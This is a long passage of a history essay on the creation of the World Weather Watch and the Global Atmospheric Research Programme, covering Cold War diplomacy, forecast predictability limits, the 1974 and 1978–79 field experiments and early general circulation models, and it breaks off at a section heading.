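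Charney called Thomas Malone, who was president of the American Meteorological Society and directed research at an insurance company. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, reconstructs what followed. At a first meeting with Rossi, the conversation turned to deliberate and accidental human interference with weather and climate. Rossi saw at once that this could justify a joint effort with other nations. In February Malone brought together a larger group, including Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau. Charney and Malone then proposed that the two superpowers start a programme to study weather processes worldwide and put forecasting on a scientific basis. Researchers could then judge whether large-scale modification of weather and climate was feasible.

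Wiesner endorsed the plan, and Kennedy was to put it to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June. The summit was a diplomatic failure. The Berlin Wall went up in August, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September. But Kennedy was due to address the UN General Assembly that month. On 31 August Malone made his case again in Washington, to a group that included Wiesner and officials from the State Department and the CIA. Wiesner and one of the diplomats argued, but the group eventually agreed that the subject suited the speech.

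Kennedy (1961), in *Address to the UN General Assembly*, spoke mainly about disarmament and Berlin. In one sentence of a short passage on outer space, he promised to propose cooperation among all nations "in weather prediction and eventually in weather control". The American Institute of Physics also credits him with a phrase about understanding the processes that determine the world's climate, but that passage of the transcript does not contain it. Heymann quotes almost the same words from a report that the US National Academy of Sciences published the year after the speech.

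The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1721, *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space*, on 20 December 1961. Its section on weather recommends that states and the WMO study ways to improve forecasting and to learn more about the "basic physical forces affecting climate and the possibility of large-scale weather modification". It also asks the WMO for a report on how to organise and pay for the work. The resolution mentions climate alongside the hope of controlling the weather, but does not mention carbon dioxide.

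Heymann warns that the early part of this story rests largely on the recollections of Charney and Malone, which may contain errors and which no other records can confirm. This matters because other people were working on the same idea. The WMO already had a panel of experts on satellites, and Wexler developed the idea of a global observing system as a member. A passage in the Australian Science and Technology Heritage Centre's *International Activities*, apparently by another member, also says that Wexler proposed the World Weather Watch at the panel's meetings. Kennedy's support is well documented, since his national security adviser ordered government agencies to follow up the speech. How much Charney and Malone had to do with that support is less certain. The WMO would probably have planned some satellite-based system without them, though perhaps later and with less support from governments.

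### Prestige and satellite overflight

Kennedy's administration also had reasons that had little to do with meteorology. Many Americans doubted the value of his expensive space programme, and better forecasts were a benefit they could understand. In the May 1961 speech that set the goal of landing on the Moon, Kennedy asked Congress for $75 million for a worldwide weather satellite system, according to Andrew Blum's *The Weather Machine* (2019). The American Institute of Physics adds that an international programme promised prestige abroad and a way to learn about Soviet science.

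Officials also worried about the legality of spy satellites. An international convention of 1919 gave each state sovereignty over its airspace but set no upper limit. After a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States urgently needed another way to photograph Soviet bases. Edwards cites the historian Walter McDougall, who found that Kennedy's proposals for the peaceful use of space were covertly intended to forestall legal objections to satellites. A country that relied on satellites for weather reports would be slower to object to satellites that photographed missile silos.

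Weather satellites also helped directly with spying, because spy satellites carried limited film and could easily waste it photographing clouds. For this reason, the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American spy satellites, authorised its own small weather satellite in 1961.

Resolution 1721 declared outer space free for exploration and use by all states, but in a separate section that did not depend on the weather proposals. The Soviet Union never challenged satellite overflight, probably because it wanted to fly its own satellites over other countries. Interest in overflight may explain why the CIA sent someone to hear Malone talk about meteorology, but not why so many other governments went on paying for weather stations for decades.

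### The plan of Wexler and Bugaev

The WMO assigned its report to Wexler and Victor Bugaev, his counterpart in the Soviet weather service. They finished it by June 1962, shortly before Wexler died. Their stated purpose, reprinted in Rasmussen's *International Cooperation in Meteorology*, was to help each weather service do its work without carrying out every step itself.

According to the WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50*, the plan had three parts:

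- an observing system of land stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites;
- a telecommunication system to collect the readings and distribute the results;
- a data-processing system, in which a few world centres and a larger number of regional centres would analyse the readings and prepare forecasts for the national services.

Computer forecasting made the first part urgent because it was much more sensitive to gaps in the data. A forecaster drawing a weather map by hand could use experience to continue the lines across an empty stretch of ocean, but a computer model needs a starting value at every point of a regular three-dimensional grid. By the end of the 1950s, ten countries were using or planning computer forecasts, and some models already covered a whole hemisphere.

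Satellites could not fill these gaps alone, because meteorologists needed readings from the ground to calibrate them. Satellites therefore led to more ordinary stations as well. Forecasters were also slow to trust satellite measurements of temperature at different heights. The National Academies report that in 1969 the director of the American forecasting centre told a government scientist, "If you can make them look like radiosonde data we can use them". (A radiosonde is the instrument package that a weather balloon carries.) Satellite pictures were useful much sooner. By 1975 a hundred weather bureaus had inexpensive receivers that took them directly from the satellite.

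In 1959 most delegates to the WMO's Congress refused to let the secretariat run a permanent data centre, yet in 1963 the Congress approved the far more ambitious Watch. The new plan probably succeeded partly because it left the stations and computers in the hands of national services and gave those services something useful every day. UN support also helped, because directors could cite its resolutions when asking their governments for money. One resolution, in December 1962, also invited ICSU to plan the research that became GARP.

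Planning took four more years. In 1964 the Soviet and American weather services opened a direct line between Moscow and Washington for sending weather charts. Callahan (2014), in *Weather Satellites and the Ethos of Global Collaboration in the Cold War*, regards this "Cold Line" as the political basis for the Watch. The WMO published over 25 planning reports in 1967 alone, and its Congress that year adopted a plan for 1968 to 1971, on condition that members used the system only for peaceful purposes.

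### From a balloon to a forecast

Suppose an observer on a Pacific island releases a weather balloon in about 1970. A radiosonde hanging below it measures pressure, temperature and humidity and sends the readings back by radio. Radar on the ground tracks the balloon's drift, which shows the wind at each height. The balloon climbs about 300 metres a minute and bursts after an hour or two, often more than 25 kilometres up. Observers at other stations release balloons at the same hours, so the combined readings describe the atmosphere at one moment.

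The observer converts the readings into an international number code and sends them to the national weather centre. From there they go to a regional hub and then onto the main circuit connecting the world centres. Each hub stores the message and passes it on, sometimes by hand, so a fault on one line can delay it. At the world centre a computer combines the sounding with thousands of other reports, estimates the conditions at every point of its grid, and calculates how they will change. The results return by the same route, and regional centres add detail. The national service then uses the results to write its own forecast, so the island that launched one balloon gets a forecast based on everyone's observations.

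This works only if every station uses the same code and observes at the agreed hours. The WMO could not punish a member that did not comply, and in the 1950s it had relied on meetings and publications to put pressure on its members. Edwards points out that its standards gradually became part of the equipment. A service that used a standard radiosonde followed WMO practice without having to decide to.

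### Money and training for new states

The WMO's members paid for the observing network. Its own budget grew more than tenfold between the early 1950s and 1968, but covered meetings, publications and a secretariat in Geneva. This division of spending has probably not changed much. Zillman (2008), in *International Cooperation in Earth System Science and Services*, estimates that the world invests around $10 billion a year in meteorology, of which only 1 or 2 per cent goes specifically to international cooperation.

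When each country pays for its own weather stations, there are gaps wherever a country cannot afford them. The problem came up at the WMO's first Congress, in 1951. Libya was about to become independent, and most of its weather service's staff were foreigners who might leave. The Congress asked for a plan to keep the service going. In 1952 the WMO's aid totaled $23,000, shared among four countries.

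Some forty more countries became independent in the following years, and few had money or trained people to spare for meteorology. The WMO set up its own aid programme in 1956 and had spent about $430,000 on 34 countries by 1959. From 1964 to 1967 it spent $1.5 million, and the UN's development funds added $6.5 million. By 1972 the two had paid for some 700 expert missions and 1,500 training fellowships. The United States gave most of the WMO's share, and the Soviet Union gave about half as much, almost all of it in equipment and services.

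Donors had an interest in giving this aid, since a balloon launched in central Africa could improve forecasts in Europe. Donated instruments also spread the WMO's standards. But the aid never met the need. Rasmussen reports that radiosondes cost too much for the WMO to achieve the worldwide balloon network it had planned, and that poorer weather services kept losing the staff they had trained.

### Infrastructural globalism

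Edwards uses the term "infrastructural globalism" for attempts to reach worldwide goals by building permanent, unified systems of institutions and technology. He contrasts it with the voluntary cooperation of the old International Meteorological Organization. In the Watch, each member comes to depend on what the others supply. A government can still leave, but it would have to build its own network, which almost none could afford. Edwards therefore calls participation "quasi-obligatory".

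The distinction is useful, though the history only partly fits it. Voluntary cooperation could be very robust even before the Watch existed. Cuba and the United States went on exchanging weather data during the missile crisis of 1962. The Watch was more than twenty years old when the exchange of data came close to breaking down. In the 1980s many governments told their weather services to earn money, and some services began to claim ownership of data they had always given away. Nobody had written free exchange into the WMO's founding convention, because earlier generations had considered it too fundamental to need saying.

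The Congress of 1995 settled the dispute with Resolution 40. Members had to share "basic" data freely but could restrict the commercial use of additional data. Edwards takes most governments' compliance as evidence of how much they depended on the network. Zillman, the WMO's president from 1995 to 2003, is less confident. He thinks few people realise how close cooperation came to collapse, and that the new rules cover less than the old custom did and may be weaker. Both readings fit the outcome, since dependence on the network gave governments a strong reason to reach an agreement, but they still had to negotiate one.

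In 2021 the WMO replaced Resolution 40 with a single policy for weather, climate, water and related data. The policy requires members to exchange "core" data free of charge and without restriction, and encourages them to share "recommended" data too. The WMO's *World Weather Watch* states that member states and territories still own and operate the facilities.

A duty to share data is of little use if nobody makes the observations. In March 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff after federal job cuts, suspended balloon launches at Omaha and Rapid City and reduced them from two a day to one at six other stations. These cuts left gaps in the network of a country that had once paid for most of the WMO's aid to poorer weather services.

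### Did the network bring about agreement on warming?

Edwards also argues that governments came to agree on global warming because the weather network had matured. For three decades, by his account, political leaders could dismiss the predictions as theory and computer simulation, because observations did not yet show a clear signal above natural variation. As data accumulated, scientists reconciled measurements that had seemed contradictory. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence" supported a human influence on climate, and in 2001 it attributed most of the previous fifty years' warming to human activities. By then almost every government had taken part in the work, first through its weather service and then through the IPCC, which made the conclusions harder to ignore.

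The argument may explain why governments accepted the findings after 1995, but it cannot explain why they began to listen. The Villach statement of 1985 and the founding of the IPCC in 1988 came while the observations were, by Edwards's own account, still inconclusive. Edwards writes in *A Vast Machine* (2010) that modelling had outpaced observation, and that climate models already had a foothold in energy and environmental policy by the 1970s. The other main evidence was Keeling's carbon dioxide record, which came from a handful of instruments, not the network of weather stations. The models still depended on the weather network, however, because their builders had adopted the methods of computer forecasting and needed observations of the real atmosphere to check the results.

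Weather stations were not designed to detect slow trends either. Air cools by about 6.5°C for each kilometre of height, so a station moved 100 metres higher will read about 0.65°C lower. *A Vast Machine* puts the warming since 1900 at about 0.75°C. A forecaster can allow for the station's new height, but a climatologist who does not know about the move could miss most of a century's warming at that site.

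From the 1970s, scientists therefore checked the old records for relocated stations, changed instruments, misapplied standards and even faked logbooks. Much of this material was older than the Watch, since systematic surface readings began in the 1850s. The permanent network mattered more for the upper air, where good coverage began only in the late 1950s. Since 1990, researchers have also fed archived observations into modern forecasting models, a method called reanalysis, to produce a consistent picture of the whole atmosphere over several decades.

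Edwards is right that agreement would have been much harder to reach without the network. But the network's readings became convincing evidence of warming only after many years of corrections that daily forecasting did not require. A government could also accept the evidence without acting on it. By 2002 the George W. Bush administration acknowledged that human activity was causing a significant part of the warming but still declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions.

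## The Global Atmospheric Research Programme

The planners of the World Weather Watch wanted a research programme to accompany it and find out how much better forecasts could become and what observations that would take. The WMO and ICSU founded GARP for this purpose in October 1967. GARP had a second official aim, to understand the physical basis of climate, but its scientists designed their two main field experiments around the weather.

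### How quickly forecast errors grow

A computer forecast starts from measurements of the air, which always contain errors. Because the atmosphere is unstable, two nearly identical states grow apart until they resemble each other no more than two days picked at random. Once a forecast has diverged this far from the real weather, it is no better than a guess. The rate at which small errors grow therefore limits how far ahead anyone can predict day-to-day weather.

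Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found with very simple models that small errors double about every four days. In the mid-1960s a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Charney, examined how fast errors grow in general circulation models, which calculate the motion and heat of the whole atmosphere from physical laws. Researchers run such a model twice, with starting temperatures that differ by perhaps a tenth of a degree, and measure how far the two runs drift apart. UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, which excerpts the memoirs of the climate modeller Warren Washington, describes the first such test of a model built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa in Los Angeles. They ran the test on a medical school's computer that stood idle at weekends.

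The models gave different answers, as *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* recounts. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, small errors grew slowly for about 30 simulated days because the winds followed nearly regular cycles. When the cycles broke down, errors began to double every six or seven days. The panel remarked that the first phase did not look much like the real atmosphere. In Mintz and Arakawa's model, errors doubled in about five days. The panel used this figure to estimate that detailed forecasts were possible for about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. Its report, the National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966), gave about twice as many pages to satellites, balloons and other technical questions as to the science.

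Suppose that the error at the start of a forecast is one eighth of the maximum, which is the error of a random guess. If errors double every five days, it reaches a quarter of the maximum after 5 days, half after 10 and the maximum after 15. In general,

days until the forecast is worthless = 5 × log₂(maximum error ÷ starting error).

Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the logarithm here is 3. Observations that halved the starting error, to one sixteenth, would allow one more doubling and so add five days. Each further five days would require halving the error again, which soon becomes impossible.

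In the real atmosphere, errors grow more slowly as they approach the maximum, so the last doubling takes longer than the first. But Lorenz argued in 1969 that finer observations would bring smaller gains than this example suggests. Physics Today illustrates the argument with a model whose forecasts are good for seven days. If its grid becomes twice as fine, the model can represent smaller eddies, but errors in small eddies grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the forecast range rises to 10.5 days instead of 14. If each further refinement added half as much as the one before, the range would never pass 14 days.

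By the mid-1970s the estimates were less hopeful. Lorenz (1975) wrote in *Climatic Predictability*, a paper in a GARP report, that the newer large models mostly gave a doubling time of two to four days. With a three-day doubling time, the error in the example reaches its maximum after nine days instead of 15. Errors in movements too small for any network to observe would produce temperature errors of about one degree in the larger weather systems within a day or so. Lorenz still concluded that the absolute limit was a few weeks.

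*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* calls the two-week figure a reasonable extrapolation from early models, not a law of physics. That is fair, but the case for GARP did not depend on the exact figure. Bo Döös, who directed GARP's planning staff, recalls in the Spanish edition of the WMO's bulletin (Boletín OMM, 2004) that forecasts of large-scale motion were useful for only a few days, although theory allowed one to two weeks. Even if the limit were ten days, forecasts could still improve a lot.

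The missing observations had to be global because weather systems and forecast errors travel. A forecast for Europe two days ahead needs good data from the Atlantic, but one for ten days ahead may depend on the air over the Pacific or the tropics. Charney had argued in 1962 that new stations and weather ships could never fill such gaps. He proposed a large effort for a limited time, like the IGY. Scientists would spend five to ten years developing instruments for satellites, aircraft, balloons and buoys, then measure the whole atmosphere once or twice a day for several weeks or months. They would use the results to build and test better models.

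### From Resolution 1802 to the Stockholm conference

After Kennedy's speech of 1961, the UN first turned to the WMO, but Malone wanted academic scientists to have a strong position in the research. In 1962 he was a volunteer aide to the US assistant secretary of commerce whose department included the Weather Bureau, and by his own account he used that role to propose a second UN resolution. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1802 on 14 December 1962. It left the WMO in the lead but invited ICSU, through its unions and national academies, to develop a research programme to complement the WMO's.

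ICSU then had to decide which of its bodies should do the work. Heymann reconstructs the dispute largely from Bolin's letters. The American national committee wanted a special committee like the one that had run the IGY. Many ICSU officials preferred a committee drawn from several unions. The union for geodesy and geophysics wanted to keep the programme for itself, while many in its meteorological association thought the programme belonged to the association. Graham Sutton, head of the British Met Office, thought it should belong to the WMO alone. Malone hosted the geophysics union's assembly in Berkeley in August 1963, but the union's council voted against a special committee.

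In November 1963 ICSU created an inter-union committee with Bolin as chairman. Four unions and five associations could nominate members, which made the committee much larger than Bolin and Malone had hoped. Bolin tried to bring in Charney but failed. He complained to a colleague that the formal difficulties were "just unbelievable" and that it was wrong to start a new programme from the top.

Bolin scheduled the committee's next meeting for May 1964 in Florence, where ICSU's Committee on Space Research was holding its assembly. Only the United States had submitted a detailed plan, though West Germany, Thailand, Israel and New Zealand had sent smaller proposals. Bolin persuaded the inter-union committee to support the American plan, dissolve and pass the work to a new working group of the space committee. Five days later the space committee agreed to set up the group, with Bolin in charge.

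This pleased Malone but not Joseph Kaplan, the president of the geophysics union, which would have lost control. In June ICSU's executive committee accepted the American plan and agreed to end the inter-union committee, but put the planning under the geophysics union. Kaplan and Bolin were then free to choose a small committee. Bolin became its chairman and Malone its secretary, and its members included two Soviet scientists, Alexander Oboukhov and Kirill Kondratiev.

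Reginald Sutcliffe, a British meteorologist and vice-president of the meteorological association, objected to giving such power to "a few dynamicists chosen on an individual basis" (dynamicists study the motion of the air). He thought it was more important to encourage atmospheric science as a whole than to let some enthusiasts press on with their own plans. He may also have wanted a larger role for the WMO, since he had earlier urged it to start a research programme. Heymann warns that Sutcliffe's motives are not clear from the letters.

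Sutcliffe had a point about breadth. An American outline of January 1963 had covered forecasting, the upper atmosphere, atmospheric chemistry and climatology, although it put forecasting first. A broader committee might have given more attention to atmospheric chemistry, which includes the study of carbon dioxide. But the inter-union committee had received only one detailed proposal, and a programme that tried to satisfy nine unions and associations might never have started. Sutcliffe later changed his mind, and in October 1967 he strongly supported GARP against John Mason, the new director of the Met Office.

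Bolin's committee met only three times, and he and Charney did most of the planning through working groups. In the summer of 1967, about seventy scientists reviewed the plans at Skepparholmen, near Stockholm. They included experts on new instruments and builders of forecasting models, so they could compare what the models needed with what the instruments could deliver. They asked for one observation a day every 400 kilometres in the middle and high latitudes and every 500 kilometres in the equatorial tropics. After ten more years of tests, the final plan relaxed the spacing to 500 kilometres in the middle and high latitudes and tightened it to 350 kilometres in the more active parts of the tropics.

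The conference also changed the plan for the programme. According to Gosset's *El primer experimento mundial del GARP* (1979), the planners of 1966 had foreseen only a single year-long global experiment, in 1972. Planners now realised that the experiment would need years of preparation and several smaller projects. Gosset, a deputy director of the French weather service, later chaired the governments' panel for the global experiment.

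### The organising committee and the money

The agreement of October 1967 created a Joint Organizing Committee of 12 scientists, which set GARP's scientific policy, and a small full-time planning staff in Geneva. Panels of specialists designed the individual projects. Each country could also have a national panel to guide its own part, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed the one in the United States. Robert White, who had led the American weather service, later praised the WMO and ICSU for letting the committee work with "great independence and freedom".

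The committee could decide what scientists needed to measure, but it had no ships, satellites or weather stations, so its independence was limited by what governments would pay for. The American Institute of Physics writes that GARP's successor, like other international science programmes, had no significant funds of its own. Most contributions came in kind, such as a ship with its crew or a satellite that a country was launching anyway.

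For this reason GARP had no central budget that would show its full cost, but figures for related spending give an idea of the scale. A 1962 American academy report recommended raising national spending on atmospheric research from $217 million in 1961 to $605 million in 1971. The WMO's members gave $45.3 million between 1968 and 1978 to a voluntary fund for equipment and training in poorer weather services, according to the Executive Office of the President's *World Weather Program Plan for Fiscal Years 1980 and 1981* (1980). About $16 million of this came from the United States. The fund served the World Weather Watch but also helped prepare the global experiment. The United States used it to offer 15 radars for tracking balloons and 24 receivers for satellite pictures, and installed them at places as remote as Boa Vista in the Brazilian Amazon.

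Governments took years to make firm promises for the global experiment. At a conference in Geneva in 1972, 37 states said they intended to take part. The WMO then set up an intergovernmental panel, which began with ten countries and first met in 1974. By 1975 Döös and the planning staff were optimistic, but the remaining offers came in slowly. After another meeting of governments in February 1976, the plan still lacked some of the ships, balloons and buoys it needed for the tropics and the southern hemisphere.

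Formal appeals from the WMO and ICSU were not enough, so the staff began visiting governments. Officially they came to explain the experiment and how it would benefit the country, but their main purpose was to obtain more contributions. Döös writes that they learned which arguments worked, some unexpected, and that the visits eventually closed the gaps. China was a special case because it belonged to the WMO but not to ICSU. The agreement between the two organisations allowed either to take sole responsibility for a task, and Döös and a senior WMO official used this clause to negotiate with the Chinese foreign ministry in Beijing. China provided two ships.

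Governments therefore operated GARP together, although scientists led its planning. The programme gave officials in dozens of countries practice in working with atmospheric scientists. But its staff offered those officials better weather forecasts, and a country could contribute a ship without taking a view on carbon dioxide.

GARP gave its forecasting aim more weight than its climate aim. The International Science Council describes the programme's goal as understanding how predictable the atmosphere is and extending daily forecasts beyond two weeks, which was more than the 1966 panel had thought possible in winter. The American Institute of Physics says that the organisers had the rising carbon dioxide curve in mind and meant to study climate too, but it also quotes a scientist who recalled that climate "was considered a very subordinate field". Even so, when droughts in the early 1970s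 made governments worry about climate, GARP's committee could give the subject more attention without asking for a new mandate, because it was already an official aim.

### The tropical Atlantic experiment of 1974

The GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment addressed a weakness shared by forecasting and climate models, which could not represent individual tropical clouds. Water evaporates from warm tropical seas and releases heat when it condenses in tall cumulus clouds, and this heat helps drive winds far beyond the tropics. But a cumulus cloud may be only a few kilometres across, while the points on a model's grid were hundreds of kilometres apart. Modellers therefore had to estimate the combined effect of many clouds from the average conditions around them, a method called parameterisation. To find a good rule for this, they needed simultaneous measurements of the clouds, the sea and the surrounding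 air.

Ships and aircraft took these measurements in three phases between June and September 1974, across a wide stretch of the tropical Atlantic. The American Institute of Physics counts a dozen aircraft and 40 research ships from 20 nations. Perry (1975), in *The Global Atmospheric Research Program*, gives about 40 ships, 13 aircraft and 4,000 scientists and technicians. A satellite observed the clouds from a fixed position above the equator. A few months earlier, a smaller fleet in the China Sea had studied how the warm Kuroshio current heats cold air arriving from Asia.

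The International Science Council says the Atlantic experiment gave new insights into how tropical weather systems organise themselves and how they are linked to the wider tropical circulation and the temperature of the sea surface. These results mattered as much for climate models as for forecasting, since both need a rule for representing clouds. The experiment was also a rehearsal that, according to Gosset, let GARP's managers discover, on a fairly small scale, the problems of running a project with about twenty countries.

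### The global experiment of 1978–79

The planners postponed the global experiment from 1972 to 1977 and then to 1979. Its official name was the First GARP Global Experiment, but many people found this odd and called it the Global Weather Experiment. It was a test of ways to observe and study the weather, not an attempt to change it. The observing year ran from 1 December 1978 to November 1979. Some instruments were too expensive to operate for a whole year, so they ran only during two special periods, from 5 January to 5 March and from 1 May to 30 June 1979.

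The permanent network was very uneven. Gosset reports that nearly half of all balloon stations lay between 30° and 50° north, in less than a sixth of the Earth's area, while only 5 per cent lay within 10° of the equator. That equatorial band covers about 17 per cent of the Earth's surface, not the 35 per cent he gives. The tropics had far too few stations, and the southern oceans had almost none.

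Satellite data still had to be supplemented with surface readings, especially of air pressure, and persistent cloud over the southern oceans interfered with satellite measurements of the lower air. Near the equator, wind is hard to calculate from temperature and pressure, so the experiment needed direct wind measurements there. The planners combined several systems, each covering some of the others' gaps.

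| Observing system | Planned | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites above fixed points on the equator | 5 | 5 |
| Satellites in orbits over the poles | 4 | 4 |
| Ships measuring tropical winds | 50 in each special period | 40 in the first, 43 in the second |
| Aircraft flights dropping instruments over tropical seas | 5 a day | 6 a day |
| High-altitude balloons drifting over the tropics | 300 | About 160 in each special period |
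| Drifting buoys in the southern hemisphere | 300 | More than 300 |

The ships released balloons twice a day. American aircraft flying from Hawaii, Acapulco, Ascension Island and Diego Garcia dropped instruments on parachutes about every 350 kilometres, making over 4,000 successful soundings of the tropical air. The drifting balloons floated at about 14 kilometres, and their movement showed the wind at that height. About 80 airliners recorded more than 600,000 reports of wind and temperature for later use, and 17 others sent 270,000 reports by satellite in flight.

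The data from buoys and drifting balloons depended on a single American satellite, TIROS-N, which went into orbit in October 1978 and nearly failed that autumn. The organisers held an emergency meeting on whether to postpone the experiment, but the operators saved the satellite.

Accounts of the experiment count participating countries differently. The Executive Office of the President gives over 140 in one place and 67 in another. The larger figure includes almost all of the WMO's 147 members, which contributed through their ordinary weather stations. The smaller one covers countries that provided something extra, such as a ship or a data centre, for the global experiment or the regional studies attached to it. The usual count for the IGY is also 67, by coincidence. Counts of the tropical ships vary too, because more than 50 took part at some point but only about 40 were working at any one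 time. The Soviet Union sent 13 and the United States six.

The regional studies gave some governments a more direct reason to join. Scientists from 23 nations, most of them Asian, studied the winter monsoon from Kuala Lumpur and the summer monsoon from New Delhi. Tens of millions of farmers depended on those rains. Another project studied the West African monsoon, soon after the region's worst drought on record. These projects were about climate in the everyday sense, but they focused more on the coming season's rainfall than on how temperatures might change over the next century.

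### When was the satellite system ready?

The observing system described in Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics could not have been complete in 1973, the date he gives. He counts seven satellites, four American and one each from the Soviet Union, the European Space Agency and Japan. But the United States did not launch the first satellite of its operational system above the equator until May 1974. Japan launched its first in July 1977, and the European Space Agency followed in November 1977.

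The Soviet geostationary satellite was still not ready when the experiment began, so the Americans moved GOES-1, an older satellite with some failed systems, over the Indian Ocean in its place. They could control only two geostationary satellites at once, so the European Space Agency ran GOES-1 from a station in Spain with American equipment. The late change may explain why the Executive Office of the President lists four geostationary satellites in a table but describes five in the text.

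The United States and the Soviet Union had weather satellites in lower orbits before 1973, but the international system above the equator was still only a plan that year. Döös writes that detailed plans for the new observing systems were ready in 1972, with 1977 as the target, and Weart's date probably refers to those plans. In 1979 nine satellites were in use, five above the equator and four in polar orbits. The complex organisation took longer to produce results than Weart suggests.

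### Data and forecasts

No single centre could handle all the readings, so 22 data centres around the world shared the first stage of the work. They sent the checked data to the world data centres in the United States and the Soviet Union. The European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts in England and the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton then combined the data into a consistent picture of the atmosphere for each day. The complete record was more than 14 billion bits, or nearly two gigabytes. In April 1980, five months after the observations ended, the data for three months of the year were ready, and the organisers expected the rest by August. The IGY's weather data had taken more than two years.

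The extra readings also went straight to forecasters. The American forecasting centre received about 2,200 upper-air observations a day early in the build-up year and 2,846 in the busiest part of the second special period, a rise of 29 per cent. The organisers expected this to improve routine forecasts only slightly at first, and hoped to gain more from repeated tests afterwards. A researcher could run a forecast from the full data, then run it again without the tropical winds or the satellite temperatures. The difference in accuracy would help weather services decide whether those observations were worth their cost.

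The International Science Council says the experiment laid the scientific foundation for redesigning the World Weather Watch. This is credible, because choosing the best mix of instruments was one of the experiment's main aims, and the satellite relay on airliners was meant for permanent use from the start. It is harder to say how many days of useful forecasting GARP added. By 1980 the American centre could give guidance on weather patterns over the northern hemisphere six to ten days ahead, but the Executive Office of the President credits improved models and new methods of analysis as well as the new data. Computers were also getting faster. A fair test would have to run the same model with and without GARP's observations, and even that would not measure GARP's contribution to the model.

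### One year of weather and a slow warming

The global experiment could not detect greenhouse warming, and its planners did not expect it to. Climate was one of its four objectives, but only as far as one year of observations would allow. The Earth's surface had warmed by less than 0.01°C a year on average since 1900, while the experiment's buoys measured sea temperature to within about 1°C. Averaging readings from many buoys reduces random errors, but a single year still cannot show a trend. The long carbon dioxide record continued separately at Mauna Loa and three other American observatories in a WMO monitoring network.

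GARP's work on forecast errors did not rule out predictions of warming, even though nobody can forecast the weather three weeks ahead. Lorenz explained why by separating two kinds of climate prediction. One concerns how averages will change over time, for instance whether next winter will be colder than normal. The other concerns how they would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, and does not require forecasting the weather on any particular day. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature on a given day next July, but in Europe July will be warmer than January.

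Lorenz did not think the second kind was easy. The climate also changes by itself, partly because sea temperatures vary slowly, and a short model run may fall in an unusual period. A researcher who compared two such runs, one with normal and one with doubled carbon dioxide, might mistake a natural change for an effect of the gas. The runs therefore have to last longer than the natural swings. But in 1975 the large models ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so simulating a century would have taken at least a year.

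## Climate models and the centres that built them

One year of observations could not show a slow warming, so scientists had to calculate how much warming to expect. By the 1970s their main tool was the general circulation model, which only a few laboratories could build. Three of the five best-known centres were older than GARP, and national governments paid for nearly all of the work. This weakens the case for crediting the IGY or GARP with the warming estimate that American scientists gave the White House in 1979.

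### How a general circulation model works

A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into boxes by laying a grid of latitude and longitude over the Earth's surface and splitting the column of air above each cell into layers. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), usually called the Charney report, describes a NASA model with cells of 8° of latitude by 10° of longitude and seven layers. This gave about 800 columns and fewer than 6,000 boxes. Near the equator, each column covered about a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Egypt.

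The computer stores the temperature, wind and humidity of every box and calculates how they will change over the next few minutes. It uses Newton's laws of motion to work out how differences in pressure, the Earth's rotation and friction change the wind. Sunlight, infrared radiation, condensing water and air from neighbouring boxes change the temperature. The computer also tracks the air and water that pass from box to box. It then uses the results as the starting point for calculating the next few minutes.

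The time steps must be short, because the calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance can cross a box in one step. The fastest waves in such a model travel at about 300 metres a second. With grid points 500 kilometres apart, the longest safe step is 500,000 ÷ 300 seconds, or about 28 minutes, and a simulated century takes nearly 1.9 million steps. Halving the spacing gives four times as many columns and twice as many steps, so the same century needs eight times as much computing.

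Clouds are smaller than a climate model's grid boxes, so modellers have to approximate them. In the 1970s the model at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton used a simple rule that mixed a layer's heat and moisture upwards when its air became both saturated and unstable. The model at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies also let clouds rise through drier, stable layers, but did not let them mix with the surrounding air, so they rose too high. Modellers could adjust either rule until the model reproduced the present climate, but as Charney and colleagues pointed out, that did not guarantee that the clouds would respond correctly to more carbon dioxide.

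### From weather forecasts to climate

Forecasting models use the same equations as climate models. The first computer forecast, in 1950, took more than 24 hours to calculate 24 hours of weather, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2025). A forecaster starts from the measured weather and stops after a few days, when errors have made the result unreliable. A climate modeller can start from almost any state, run the model until its averages settle and discard the early part. Those averages depend mainly on sunlight, the composition of the air and the Earth's surface, and very little on the starting weather.

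Norman Phillips, a meteorologist in Princeton, simulated the circulation of the atmosphere in 1955 with a model of only two layers. He began with air almost at rest, heated the tropics and cooled the polar regions. A jet stream and travelling storms developed by themselves, much like the real ones, but the calculation broke down after about a month. Mathematicians had tried since the nineteenth century to derive the winds of a heated, rotating planet with pencil and paper. The American Institute of Physics, in *Climate is governed by the general circulation of the atmosphere*, calls their best arguments plausible but "mere hand-waving".

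Longer runs need more careful arithmetic. The air above one square metre of ground takes about 10 million joules to warm by 1°C. If a faulty formula added one watt to that column, the air would warm by less than 0.1°C in ten days, which hardly matters in a forecast. Over a year it would add more than 31 million joules, enough to warm the air by 3°C if nothing offset it. That is as large as the greenhouse warming modellers hoped to calculate. In 1966 Akio Arakawa published a way of calculating the winds that did not create energy artificially, and other groups adopted it.

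Climate modellers also had to include processes that forecasters could leave out. Sea temperature barely changes in a week, so a forecaster can hold it fixed. Modellers studying warming have to let it rise, because holding it fixed would suppress the effect they are studying.

### Who founded the centres

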